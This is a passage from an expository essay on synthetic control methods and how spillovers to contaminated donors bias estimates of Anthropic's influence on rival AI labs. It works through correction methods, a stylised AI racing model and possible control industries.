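The President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and an internal team to check that the controls work. The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary,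 has no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models.

Anthropic could have helped bring about the accord. Its restriction of Mythos may have drawn officials' attention to what frontier models could do to computer security. Amodei was also publicly calling for slower development that month, but so were other companies' leaders. The government had its own reasons to act, and nobody has shown how much difference Anthropic made.

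The accord's effect on other developers can be part common shock and part spillover. Suppose the accord leads every signatory to commission three more outside audits a year, and a weaker accord would have led to two more if Anthropic had never existed. Two of the three extra audits at OpenAI would then be part of a common shock, and the third would be a spillover. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed, so the accord reached all three donors that a lenient replacement study might use.

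Even a pure common shock can mislead if it affects companies unequally, just as falling oil prices hurt Iran more than its donors. Anthropic had published a safety framework more than two years before SB 53 required one, so complying with that part of the law probably took it little effort, while a developer without a framework had to write one. If the researcher scores companies on their frameworks, the law narrows Anthropic's lead, and someone could easily conclude that Anthropic had become less committed to safety.

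### What rivals do when one lab holds back

Gan also uses a mathematical model to work out how rivals might respond to a lab that slows down. The results follow from the model's assumptions and from inputs that describe a scenario, so they aren't estimates of how any real company behaves.

In the main version, three identical labs are developing AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses a fixed share to devote to making its models more capable, with the rest going to customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster research also leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab tries to maximise

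(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (Π × p + B)

where Π is the value of the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Labs in this model go too fast for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Each can also gain by taking the prize from the others, although this gains the group nothing. Gan chooses how much arriving early matters so that the racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. They then finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a published scenario. If a single rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their combined payoff, they would devote 0.06% of their computing power to capability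 research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

One might expect rivals to relax when a competitor slows down, or to seize the chance to pull ahead. Both can happen in the model. When one lab slows, each rival's chance of winning rises, and this changes what the rival gains from going faster. As a proportion of its payoff, the gain from finishing a little earlier is proportional to

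Π × p × (1 − p) / (B + Π × p)

The top of the fraction grows as p rises from one third towards one half, because extra speed makes more difference in a close contest between two labs. But the bottom grows too, because a lab with a better chance of winning has more to lose in a catastrophe. The second effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with B, so the rivals slow down, but they speed up if the prize is small.

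When one of N equal labs holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N × (N − 2) and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan sets Π at 3 times B, so when one of three labs holds back very slightly, the others don't react. But if that lab almost drops out, each rival's chance of winning approaches one half. With B equal to 1, the fraction falls from 0.33 to 0.30, so the rivals slow down. If Π were half of B, the fraction would rise from 0.095 to 0.100, and they would speed up.

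The table shows what happens in Gan's model when one lab limits its capability research and the other two choose their best response. If no lab does this, all three devote 50% to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all three do | Part of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
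|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, which gives some support to the hope that restraint spreads. But one lab acting alone achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all three would. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in this model either, because it leaves every lab free to choose its research share. If audits led all three labs to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%.

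The critics can find support in the same model. With two labs, each devotes 11% to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Adding a third lab leads the other two to do much more capability research, raising each lab's share to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. This comparison assumes that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

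The third lab in that comparison wants the prize as much as the others do. No lab in the model cares about safety for its own sake, and none can share a safety technique or set an example. Each lab also chooses its research share once and keeps to it, so a rival can't wait to see whether a promise of restraint holds. The model therefore leaves out much of what Anthropic's defenders have in mind. The 75% risk is at the high end of the range Gan considers.

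The model shows how interference would affect a comparison of labs. In the first row of the table, one lab's restraint has lowered its research share by almost 50 points, from 50% to 0.06%. But its rivals' shares have also fallen, to 35%, so a researcher who treated the rivals as unaffected donors would measure a reduction of only about 35 points.

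## What a contaminated donor does to the estimate, and what corrections require

Any synthetic control with contaminated donors has the kind of error that appears in Gan's example, and a short derivation gives its exact size.

Assume that everything else about the method works. The weights reproduce the lab's untreated outcome exactly, both before and after the treatment:

Y1(untreated) = w2·Y2(untreated) + w3·Y3(untreated) + …

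After the treatment, the donors' untreated outcomes are no longer on record. The researcher sees each donor's untreated outcome plus its spillover, written S. The blend of recorded outcomes is therefore

blend = Y1(untreated) + w2·S2 + w3·S3 + …

Subtracting this blend from the lab's recorded outcome, Y1(treated), gives

estimate = true effect − (w2·S2 + w3·S3 + …)

*The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2026) derives the same formula and adds a second error from imperfect weights. A longer record or a closer early fit can reduce that second error, but neither reduces the error from spillovers, which didn't exist when the researcher chose the weights.

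Here is an invented example in which the outcome is the percentage of staff who work on safety.

| | Weight | Without the treatment | Change caused by the treatment | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Donor B | 0.3 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Donor C | 0.2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Blend | | 10 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| Lab | | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The treatment raised the lab's share by 3 points, but the researcher compares the lab's 13 with the blend's 11.3 and reports an effect of 1.7. The missing 1.3 points are the weighted sum of the spillovers, 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.

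Suppose the treatment raises the share by the same amount, D, at the lab and at every donor. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the spillovers is also D, and the estimate is D − D = 0. This holds for any value of D and any choice of weights that sum to one.

Positive spillovers make the estimate too low, and negative ones make it too high. If the spillovers in the table were −2, −1 and 0, the estimate would be 4.3. Spillovers of opposite signs can cancel out.

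Contamination can distort a synthetic control more than it distorts a simple average. In the table, an equal blend of the three donors would have included a spillover of 1 point instead of 1.3. Cao and Dowd warn that when spillovers travel along the same connections that make units move together, the method tends to give the most weight to the donors with the largest spillovers.

### What happens when researchers drop the donor

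The obvious fix is to drop every donor that may have received a spillover. In the German study, Austria is the donor most likely to have received one, and it also has the largest weight in synthetic West Germany.

When Di Stefano and Mellace dropped Austria from the donors, they estimated that reunification cost West Germans an average of $2,387 per head a year between 1990 and 2003. Using their own method, which keeps Austria and corrects for the spillover, they estimated a loss of $1,677. The estimated loss is about 42% larger without Austria than with the correction. Keeping Austria without correction gives a loss of $1,570, which is much closer to the corrected figure.

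Without Austria, the blend has to rely on less similar countries. The weight on the United States rises from 0.22 to 0.40 and on the Netherlands from 0.09 to 0.30. Before reunification, the new blend typically missed West German income by $261 a year, compared with $119 with Austria included. If the corrected figure is about right, dropping Austria introduced a much bigger error than it removed. This can't be proved because nobody knows the true effect, but the worse fit before 1990 is a reason to distrust the estimate without Austria either way.

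In a study of Anthropic, OpenAI could easily be a heavily weighted donor that is also contaminated, as Austria may have been in the study of German reunification. OpenAI is the most similar rival and an obvious candidate for a spillover.

Nevada is the suspected contaminated donor in the California study, because smokers could buy cigarettes there to avoid the extra 25 cents a packet that California charged from 1989. Cao and Dowd first built a synthetic California from 37 states that they considered unaffected. For 1990, this gave an estimated effect of +0.8 packs per person, which is close to zero. Adding Nevada to the donor pool changed the estimate to −4.3 packs, probably because extra sales in Nevada raised the synthetic California's figure and made the real state appear to have cut back more. The gap between the two estimates later shrank and changed sign, so including Nevada didn't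 exaggerate the effect in every year.

They then estimated Nevada's spillover directly, with a method explained below. It was about 15 extra packs per person in 1989, 27 in 1990 and 4 in 1991. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 40 packs for 1990.

The spillover estimates also change a lot with the choice of states. Ten of the states in the main analysis didn't border California but had adopted their own tobacco policies. Without those ten, Nevada's spillover in 1990 rises to 38 packs, and Arizona's goes from −11 to +5. California's own average effect barely changes, from −9.4 to −10.1 packs. A researcher who only wants the effect on California therefore has little reason to worry, but estimating what a lab's existence did to the whole industry requires the unstable spillover estimates.

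### Solving for the spillover

Di Stefano and Mellace call their correction the inclusive synthetic control method. It builds a synthetic version of each contaminated donor as well as of the treated unit. Synthetic West Germany contains 42% Austria, and synthetic Austria contains 33% West Germany. By the bias formula, and ignoring errors in the weights,

West German estimate = West German effect − 0.42 × Austrian spillover

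Austrian estimate = Austrian spillover − 0.33 × West German effect

The two estimates average −$1,570 for West Germany and +$304 for Austria. Austria's estimate would be positive even if reunification had no effect on Austrian incomes, because a third of synthetic Austria is West Germany, whose income had fallen below its expected path.

With two equations and two unknowns, the researcher can solve for both effects:

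West German effect = (−1,570 + 0.42 × 304) / (1 − 0.42 × 0.33) ≈ −1,674

The published figure is −1,677, and the small difference comes from rounding the weights. The same calculation changes Austria's apparent gain to a loss of about $254 a year, which is too small to distinguish from the method's ordinary errors.

Each additional contaminated donor adds one equation and one unknown. Treating Switzerland and the Netherlands as contaminated too gives an average West German effect of −$1,752, so the result doesn't depend much on whether Austria is the only donor treated as contaminated. It depends more on how the researcher builds synthetic Austria. Excluding West Germany from it shrinks the corrected effect to −$1,394, although that version did worse when the researchers tested it on data from the 1980s.

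The method allows spillovers of any size, and they can differ between donors and change every year. But the researcher has to say in advance which donors may be contaminated, and needs a good synthetic version of each of those.

Large weights between the contaminated units also amplify error. The division in the last formula multiplies any error in the two blends by 1 / (1 − 0.42 × 0.33), or about 1.16. Di Stefano and Mellace regard values below 1.25 as safe. If Anthropic made up 80% of synthetic OpenAI and OpenAI made up 80% of synthetic Anthropic, the multiplier would be 1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 2.8. If each company were the other's only donor, both weights would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

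This method doesn't recover any information from Austria's income after 1990. That income includes an unknown spillover that could be any size, so it can't help to show what West Germany's income would have been. Algebraically, the corrected blend contains only clean donors, mainly Japan (0.28), the United States (0.25) and the Netherlands (0.25). Austria's income before 1990 still helps to set those weights.

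The weights on the clean donors still sum to one, so if there is only one clean donor, its weight is 1. The equations then give the same estimate as dropping every other donor.

### Writing down who is exposed

Cao and Dowd also solve for the effect and the spillovers together, but they let the researcher specify a pattern for the spillovers. They write it as

α = Aγ

Here α is the list of effects on all N units, starting with the treated one. The researcher fills in the table A before looking at the later outcomes, and the calculation estimates the unknown numbers in γ. Suppose a treated lab has three rivals, and the researcher believes that two of them receive the same spillover, s, and the third receives none. Then

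α = (effect, s, s, 0)

There are four units but only two unknowns, the effect and s. A researcher who knows which rivals are exposed but doesn't want to assume equal spillovers can give each exposed rival its own unknown.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Using only data from before the treatment, build a blend for every unit out of all the others, as if each had been the treated one. Each blend also gets a constant that absorbs any steady difference in level.
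2. After the treatment, measure how far each unit departs from its blend.
3. Find the values of γ which, once subtracted from the later outcomes, bring all the units as close as possible to their blends again.

Cao and Dowd's method uses the equations for clean donors as well as contaminated ones, which can make it more precise than the inclusive method. In one set of simulations, the true effect was 5, each of 13 exposed donors received a spillover of 3, and 37 donors were clean. When the clean donors closely resembled the treated unit, the typical error was 1.2 for Cao and Dowd's method and 1.1 for both the inclusive method and dropping the exposed donors. When the clean donors were very different from the treated unit, the typical error was 1.5 for their method, 3.8 for dropping the exposed donors and 4.6 for the inclusive method. Their method was more accurate in the second case because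 it can give some clean donors negative weights, so its blend can fall outside the donors' convex hull. But the simulations had 50 dates before the treatment and a correct list of the exposed donors, and no study of AI labs would have either.

Applied researchers usually identify exposed units from a map or a well-documented connection. Cao and Dowd collected seventeen examples. In a study of a new tramway in Florence, the exposed units were the five other streets in the same neighbourhood. A study of how an election in the Malaysian state of Sabah spread Covid-19 scaled each district's exposure by its air links with Sabah. In a study of a change in the Federal Reserve's inflation policy, Canada was the only unit listed as exposed.

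Omitting a contaminated donor from the list makes the estimate wrong again, by an amount proportional to the omitted spillover. Cao and Dowd therefore advise researchers to include any donor they suspect. They also offer a test of the pattern in A. If the pattern is right, the misfit left after the third step should be no larger than the misfits before the treatment. A large misfit is evidence against the pattern, but passing the test doesn't confirm it, especially with only one or two dates after the treatment.

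### Why somebody has to be clean

A researcher cannot, as a precaution, list every donor as exposed and give each its own unknown, because the weights must sum to one.

The weights from the first step form a matrix B, with one row per unit. Multiplying the outcomes by I − B, where I is the identity matrix, subtracts each unit's blend from its outcome to give its gap. Each unit's weights sum to 1, so every row of I − B sums to zero. If every unit's outcome rises by 10, every blend also rises by 10 and the gaps don't change. I − B therefore has rank at most N − 1, which means the N gaps contain at most N − 1 independent pieces of information about the N unknown effects.

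In the earlier example, the treatment changed the lab by 3 points and the donors by 2, 1 and 0. Suppose it had changed them by 13, 12, 11 and 10. The estimate would still be 13 − (0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.7, and the gap between each donor and its own blend would also be the same. A researcher who knows that donor C is clean can rule out the second set of numbers. Without a clean donor, the researcher can't tell from the data whether the treatment changed the lab by 3 points or 13.

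Assuming that all the donors received the same spillover greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but it doesn't help. Cao and Dowd show this with three units. Unit 1 is treated, and units 2 and 3 both receive a spillover of s. Any blend of units 2 and 3 has risen by s, so the gap for unit 1 is

effect − s

Unit 2's blend consists of unit 1, with a weight of w2, and unit 3, with the remaining 1 − w2. Its gap is

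s − w2 × effect − (1 − w2) × s = −w2 × (effect − s)

Likewise, the gap for unit 3 is −w3 × (effect − s). All three gaps depend only on the difference between the effect and the spillover, so an effect of 3 with a spillover of 1 produces the same gaps as an effect of 12 with a spillover of 10.

If unit 3 is clean, the problem usually goes away. Suppose every weight is 0.5, the effect is 3 and the spillover on unit 2 is 1. The gap for unit 1 is 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the gap for unit 2 is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Only an effect of 3 and a spillover of 1 produce both gaps.

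One clean donor is enough only if the weights connect it to the others. Cao and Dowd prove that it is enough when a chain of positive weights leads from every unit to every other. If instead Anthropic and OpenAI were each other's only donors, and Meta and Microsoft were each other's only donors, we could know that Meta is clean and still learn nothing about a change that Anthropic and OpenAI had in common.

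The two rivals in Gan's model respond identically, so the model matches the three-unit case with equal spillovers. A researcher could recover the roughly 35-point difference between the restrained lab and its rivals, but not the 50-point change at the restrained lab.

### What could take the place of a clean donor

If every donor is contaminated, a researcher can still make progress by assuming something about the relative sizes of the spillovers. Cao and Dowd give an example in which spillovers fade with distance:

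spillover on donor j = b × exp(−distance from the treated unit to donor j)

Every donor is contaminated, but there are only two unknowns, the effect and b. The distances fix the ratio between any two spillovers, and because the distances differ, they rule out the troublesome case in which every unit moved by the same amount. The researchers who tried this on the tobacco data found that closer states had larger increases in sales, but they call the assumption strong and debatable and present the result only as an illustration.

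The estimate can depend heavily on the assumed ratio between the rivals' spillovers. Suppose there are again three units, with every weight at 0.5. The treatment changes the lab by 3 points, rival A by 2 and rival B by 1, so A's spillover is twice B's. The table shows the effect a researcher would report under different assumptions about that ratio.

| Assumed ratio of A's spillover to B's | Estimated effect on the lab |
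|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 (correct) | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 12 |
| 1 | Any value |

The first four answers all fit the three gaps perfectly, so the test based on leftover misfit can't choose between them. The assumption of equal spillovers doesn't fit these gaps perfectly, but under it every value of the effect fits equally badly. The researcher would have to learn from some other source how strongly each rival was exposed.

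Sakaguchi and Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, try to estimate part of this from the period before the treatment. They start with a table of links between the units, such as shared borders or trade, and assume that each donor's outcome depends on the outcomes of the units it is linked to. A single number, ρ, measures the strength of that dependence. Their Bayesian procedure estimates ρ and the donor weights from the early data and gives a range of plausible values for every effect. It needs no clean donor, because once ρ is known, every spillover is a fixed multiple of the effect on the treated unit.

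In a simple case where each donor's spillover is 40% of the lab's effect, the ordinary estimate is 60% of the true effect, and the researcher can correct it by dividing by 0.6. If every donor copies the lab completely, this correction is impossible because it requires dividing by zero.

They applied the method to the division of Sudan in 2011, using trade to measure the links with 29 other African countries. They had only eleven years of data from before the split. They estimated that by 2015, income per head in the two Sudans would have been about 9.5% higher without the split, and that close trading partners such as Egypt and Kenya lost income too.

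Sakaguchi and Tagawa, however, disagree with Cao and Dowd about how California's tax affected Nevada, although both teams studied state cigarette sales from 1970 to 2000. Sakaguchi and Tagawa find that the tax lowered Nevada's sales, so the ordinary method understates the fall in California. Cao and Dowd find that Nevada's sales rose at first, so the ordinary method overstates California's early fall.

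The disagreement comes at least partly from how Sakaguchi and Tagawa's model is built. They estimate a positive ρ, about 0.19, meaning that neighbouring states' sales tended to rise and fall together before the tax. With a positive ρ, the model has to predict that when sales fall in California, they fall in neighbouring states too. It can't represent Californians who drive across the border to avoid the tax, because nobody had that reason to shop there before the tax. Cao and Dowd allow the sign to be positive or negative and estimate it from what happened in Nevada afterwards, so their result for the first two years seems more believable.

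The same thing could go wrong with AI labs. Two rivals may have released models more and more often for years because both were buying better chips. A statistical model of this kind would predict that when one slows down, the other does too, even if the other is speeding up to take its customers.

Not every Bayesian version accounts for spillovers. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights and the choice of donors together, based on how well the donors match the treated unit before treatment. It assumes that the treatment affected none of the donors, so a contaminated donor that matched well before treatment would stay in.

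### Testing donors one at a time

All these corrections require the researcher to know something about who is exposed. In *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) wanted to rely less on such knowledge, because a large online platform may have too many possible donors for anyone to judge individually.

In their test, the researcher fits a regression for each donor that predicts its value from all the donors' values one date earlier, using only dates before the treatment. The researcher then uses the regression to forecast the donor's first value after the treatment. If the real value falls outside a chosen range around the forecast, such as the one that should contain 80% of outcomes, the researcher drops the donor.

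A failed forecast can mean that the donor received a spillover, or that something else changed for everyone at the same time. The data can't separate these explanations, and O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee assume a spillover. If a government introduced a safety law in the same month as Anthropic's decision, the test could flag every developer that obeyed it. An 80% range also flags about one clean donor in five by chance, which is a much bigger problem with three donors than with hundreds.

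The test can also miss spillovers that arrive late, because it uses only the first date after the treatment. Averaging the data over longer periods helps, but it leaves more time for an unrelated change to make the forecast wrong. If OpenAI took three months to respond to an Anthropic policy, the researcher would need to average over at least a quarter, and in that time several developers would probably have released new models anyway.

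### What a study of AI labs could supply

The repairs need different amounts of history, different knowledge of exposure and different numbers of clean donors.

| Repair | History before the treatment | What the researcher must know about exposure | Clean donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping donors | Enough to fit the lab | Which donors are contaminated | Enough to resemble the lab |
| Inclusive synthetic control | Enough to fit the lab and every contaminated donor | Which donors are contaminated | At least one |
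| Cao and Dowd, separate spillovers | Enough to fit every unit | Which donors are contaminated | At least one |
| Cao and Dowd, fixed ratios | Enough to fit every unit | The relative size of every spillover | None, if the ratios rule out an equal change everywhere |
| Sakaguchi and Tagawa | Enough to estimate the weights and ρ | The relative strength of every link | None |
| Forecast test | Enough to forecast every donor | Little in advance | The test is meant to find them |

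If the treatment is Anthropic's founding, none of the corrections in the table can be used, because there is no earlier record. For a later decision, Anthropic's earlier influence on its rivals is less of a problem than it may seem, because it is already part of the early record and only changes caused by the decision count as spillovers. But that record is very short. The safety index has three editions from before the Mythos decision, whereas Cao and Dowd had 19 years of sales data from before the tobacco tax. Several of the corrections also require a convincing blend for each rival, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are no easier to match than Anthropic.

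How much researchers can know about a donor's exposure depends on the outcome they study. For revenue, they could measure how many customers each pair of developers shares, much as the Sudan study used trade links, because marketplace data already show buyers moving between developers. For safety practices, they have little beyond the dates when companies published their policies. Shared customers would be a poor substitute, because a company can copy a competitor's safety policy without sharing many of its customers.

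A clean donor is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could each plausibly have reacted to Anthropic's decisions. Suppose a researcher makes a good case that Meta ignored the Mythos decision, and lists the other two as contaminated with separate spillovers. Meta's weight is then 1, and Cao and Dowd's method reduces to the change at Anthropic minus the change at Meta. If Meta did react, the estimate is off by Meta's entire spillover.

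## Whether untouched donors exist outside frontier AI

If every leading rival may have reacted to Anthropic, a researcher can look for unaffected donors further from the frontier. Abadie warns that this involves a trade-off. The best donors are exposed to the same shocks as the treated unit, so they are often its neighbours, but neighbours are also the most likely to receive spillovers. Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks, the example in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025), shows this trade-off. The surrounding areas share the city's economy, but shoppers also go there to avoid the tax.

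Moving away from the frontier adds a term to the spillover formula, for shocks that the donors no longer share:

reported effect = true effect − spillovers in the blend + shocks that reach the lab but miss the blend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy raises a lab's share of staff working on safety by 3 points. In the same year, an investment boom raises the share by 2 points at every AI developer, so the lab's share rises by 5 points in total. If close rivals also copy the policy enough to add 2 points, their blend rises by 4 points and the researcher reports an effect of 1. Neither the boom nor the policy affects a blend of supermarkets, so the researcher reports 5. Donors halfway between might gain 1 point from the boom and 1 point from copying the policy. The researcher would then report the correct effect of 3, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

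### Smaller and nationally sheltered developers

Chinese developers may not be untouched, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic was also arguing for limits on chip exports, so it had a reason to stress the scale. But even a tenth as many exchanges would make these companies poor donors for any outcome that depends on how capable their models are.

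The falls in share prices after Moonshot released Kimi K3 also suggest, according to Taboga, that a company's exposure depends less on whether it is Chinese than on whether it has other businesses to rely on.

A company can copy Claude's coding skills without copying how Anthropic handles mistakes. A Chinese developer might therefore be an untouched donor if the outcome is incident disclosure, such as the number of safety incidents a company reports each quarter. But American developers disclose incidents partly because California requires it, and Chinese developers are regulated by a different government. A worldwide scare about AI could change the counts in both countries, but in ordinary quarters they would probably be only weakly related.

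Smaller Western developers such as Mistral and Cohere are more like Anthropic. They also sell models to businesses, and customer pressure could plausibly drive disclosure at all of these companies. But their staff can read everything Anthropic publishes, and Cohere already has its own safety framework.

### Software and cloud companies

Business software companies hire many of the same engineers as AI labs and go through the same swings in technology funding. They also advertise their jobs publicly, as the labs do. Epoch AI used job advertisements to compare the labs and found that sales and related work had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. A researcher could also count advertisements for security engineers at a lab and at a software company, since a shortage of them could plausibly affect both.

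The share of staff working on AI safety is harder to use with donors outside frontier AI. Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate for the frontier labs in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people among more than 11,000 staff at four labs, or 3.4%, without clearly defining who belonged in the count. Most software companies have no alignment team, so their share would be zero every month and no blend of them could match Anthropic.

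These companies aren't untouched for every outcome either. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapt its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). *The AI disruption in software is here* (Axios, 2026) reported that the selling then spread across the software sector. If a company freezes hiring after a fall like that, its mix of advertised jobs changes too. The biggest cloud companies have even closer ties to AI developers, because Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in OpenAI.

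This may not matter over a few days. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) used seven software and infrastructure firms as controls in a study of share prices around several events, including an Anthropic-related one on January 27. Its main window ran from the day before each event to the day after, so the window for the Anthropic-related event closed before the plugins came out. A study of hiring would need a window of months.

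Researchers could look for the least exposed firms. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks American firms by "AI beta", a measure of how strongly a firm's share price has recently moved with AI. Around the dates of 29 model releases, firms with a high AI beta did better than those with a low one. Choosing donors with an AI beta near zero would probably reduce spillovers, but it would also select firms that missed the boom behind much of Anthropic's growth.

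Abadie suggests checking how much the pre-treatment fit worsens when researchers discard similar donors. As with Iran's oil income, this check can fail to reveal a problem. Spruk gives a two-donor example that can be adapted to hiring. In this version, a lab's hiring depends on general growth in technology and on investment in AI, which rise in step for years. One donor is the lab's exact twin. The other is a software company that gets no AI investment but has been growing faster for unrelated reasons. Either donor, or any mixture of the two, matches the lab's early record perfectly.

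Then AI investment jumps, adding 20 points to hiring growth at the lab and its twin. A blend with a weight of 0.7 on the software company gains only 6 points, leaving a 14-point gap that the treatment didn't cause. Matching on exposure to AI as well would select the twin, but no ordinary software company depends on AI as heavily as Anthropic does.

### Nuclear power and biotechnology

Companies in other hazardous industries are probably the current donors least affected by a safety-motivated lab, since a nuclear plant has little reason to change its safety practices when Anthropic publishes a policy. American plant operators must also report many kinds of events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a researcher could compare incident disclosure over decades.

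It is hard to think of anything that would affect both reactor event reports and an AI lab's reports. Reactor events depend on the age of the plants and on long-standing industry rules. Liu and Xu warn that series that merely drift can match by chance, so a blend of nuclear operators might still match Anthropic's few early figures.

Biotechnology start-ups resemble AI labs more closely. They employ researchers, depend on investors and may wait years for revenue, so interest rates could affect total hiring in both industries. This makes them useful as donors for headcount, but much less useful for safety. Regulators largely determine how much safety work a drug company does and how long it waits between finishing trials and selling the drug, while AI developers have mostly chosen their own release dates.

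### AI labs before Anthropic existed

Anthropic can't have influenced what OpenAI and DeepMind did before anyone planned to found it. But those early records can't serve as donors in the usual way, because a synthetic control needs each donor's outcomes both before and after the treatment. A researcher would have to compare the companies at the same age, for example Anthropic's fourth year with OpenAI's.

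In 2019, its fourth year, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because of worries about misuse. This gives a record of the delay between completing a model and releasing it, but OpenAI had no commercial product then, so it had far less to lose by waiting than Anthropic would have had in 2024. A factor that explained both delays would have to depend on a company's age, but competition and demand depend on the date.

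Delays are also hard to measure because companies seldom announce when they finish a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access periods that developers and outside testers have disclosed. They include seven days for one tester of GPT-4.5 and three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days of access, but the testers reported three weeks.

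Some finished models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no current plans to release "Model 2", which it described as heavily used by its staff, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A researcher could say only that its release delay was longer than the time elapsed so far.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* avoids the problem by measuring how much later models are released in Europe than in the United States. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Delays generally became rarer, perhaps because the labs had turned from research organisations into businesses. If so, that is another reason not to rely on their early years.

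Ethereum Stack Exchange, a question site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, shows how a record without outside controls can mislead. Its users asked 8,316 questions in 2022 and only 873 in 2025. AI assistants could explain the drop, but so could the cryptocurrency slump of 2022–23, since an earlier slump had cut questions by 64% before those assistants existed. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) concludes that the site's own data can't separate the two causes.

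### Controls that worked for six months

Researchers had better controls for Stack Overflow, a much larger question site for programmers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site's weekly posts with those on four similar forums: the Russian version of Stack Overflow, the Chinese programming forum Segmentfault, and two forums covering university and research mathematics.

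These forums had the same question-and-answer format but were less exposed to ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't offer it in Russia or China, although people could get around the block. The free version was also bad at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. Neither limitation had much to do with how busy the forums would have been without ChatGPT.

The data covered 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 25 weeks after. The researchers used a simpler relative of synthetic control that doesn't fit weights. They subtracted the average change at the comparison forums from the change at Stack Overflow. Posts fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers called 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT had probably taken some posts from the other forums too. They also cite a synthetic control study by Burtch and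 colleagues that found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

The comparison stops before 2024, even though later figures for Stack Overflow were available. By then the four forums were no longer valid controls, because people in Russia and China could use models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and models had become much better at mathematics.

Later research casts doubt on how far such results generalise. Ibrahim and Zaki's *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares 26 Reddit communities offering practical advice on subjects such as law and technical support with 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

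They object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites leaves anything that affected only Stack Overflow in the estimate. This can be a serious problem. In their own data, posts in Reddit communities for idle curiosity fell 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. That looks like a large effect, but those posts had already been falling by about 18% a year. Programmers may have had more reason to switch to ChatGPT than Reddit users did, though, and Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by about a third within six months, much faster than they had been falling before.

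The equivalent control for Anthropic would be a frontier developer that couldn't react to Anthropic, for some reason unrelated to how that developer would otherwise have behaved. It would have to be cut off from Anthropic's models, research and staff, and the MiniMax episode suggests that being in another country isn't enough.

### Questions with a better chance

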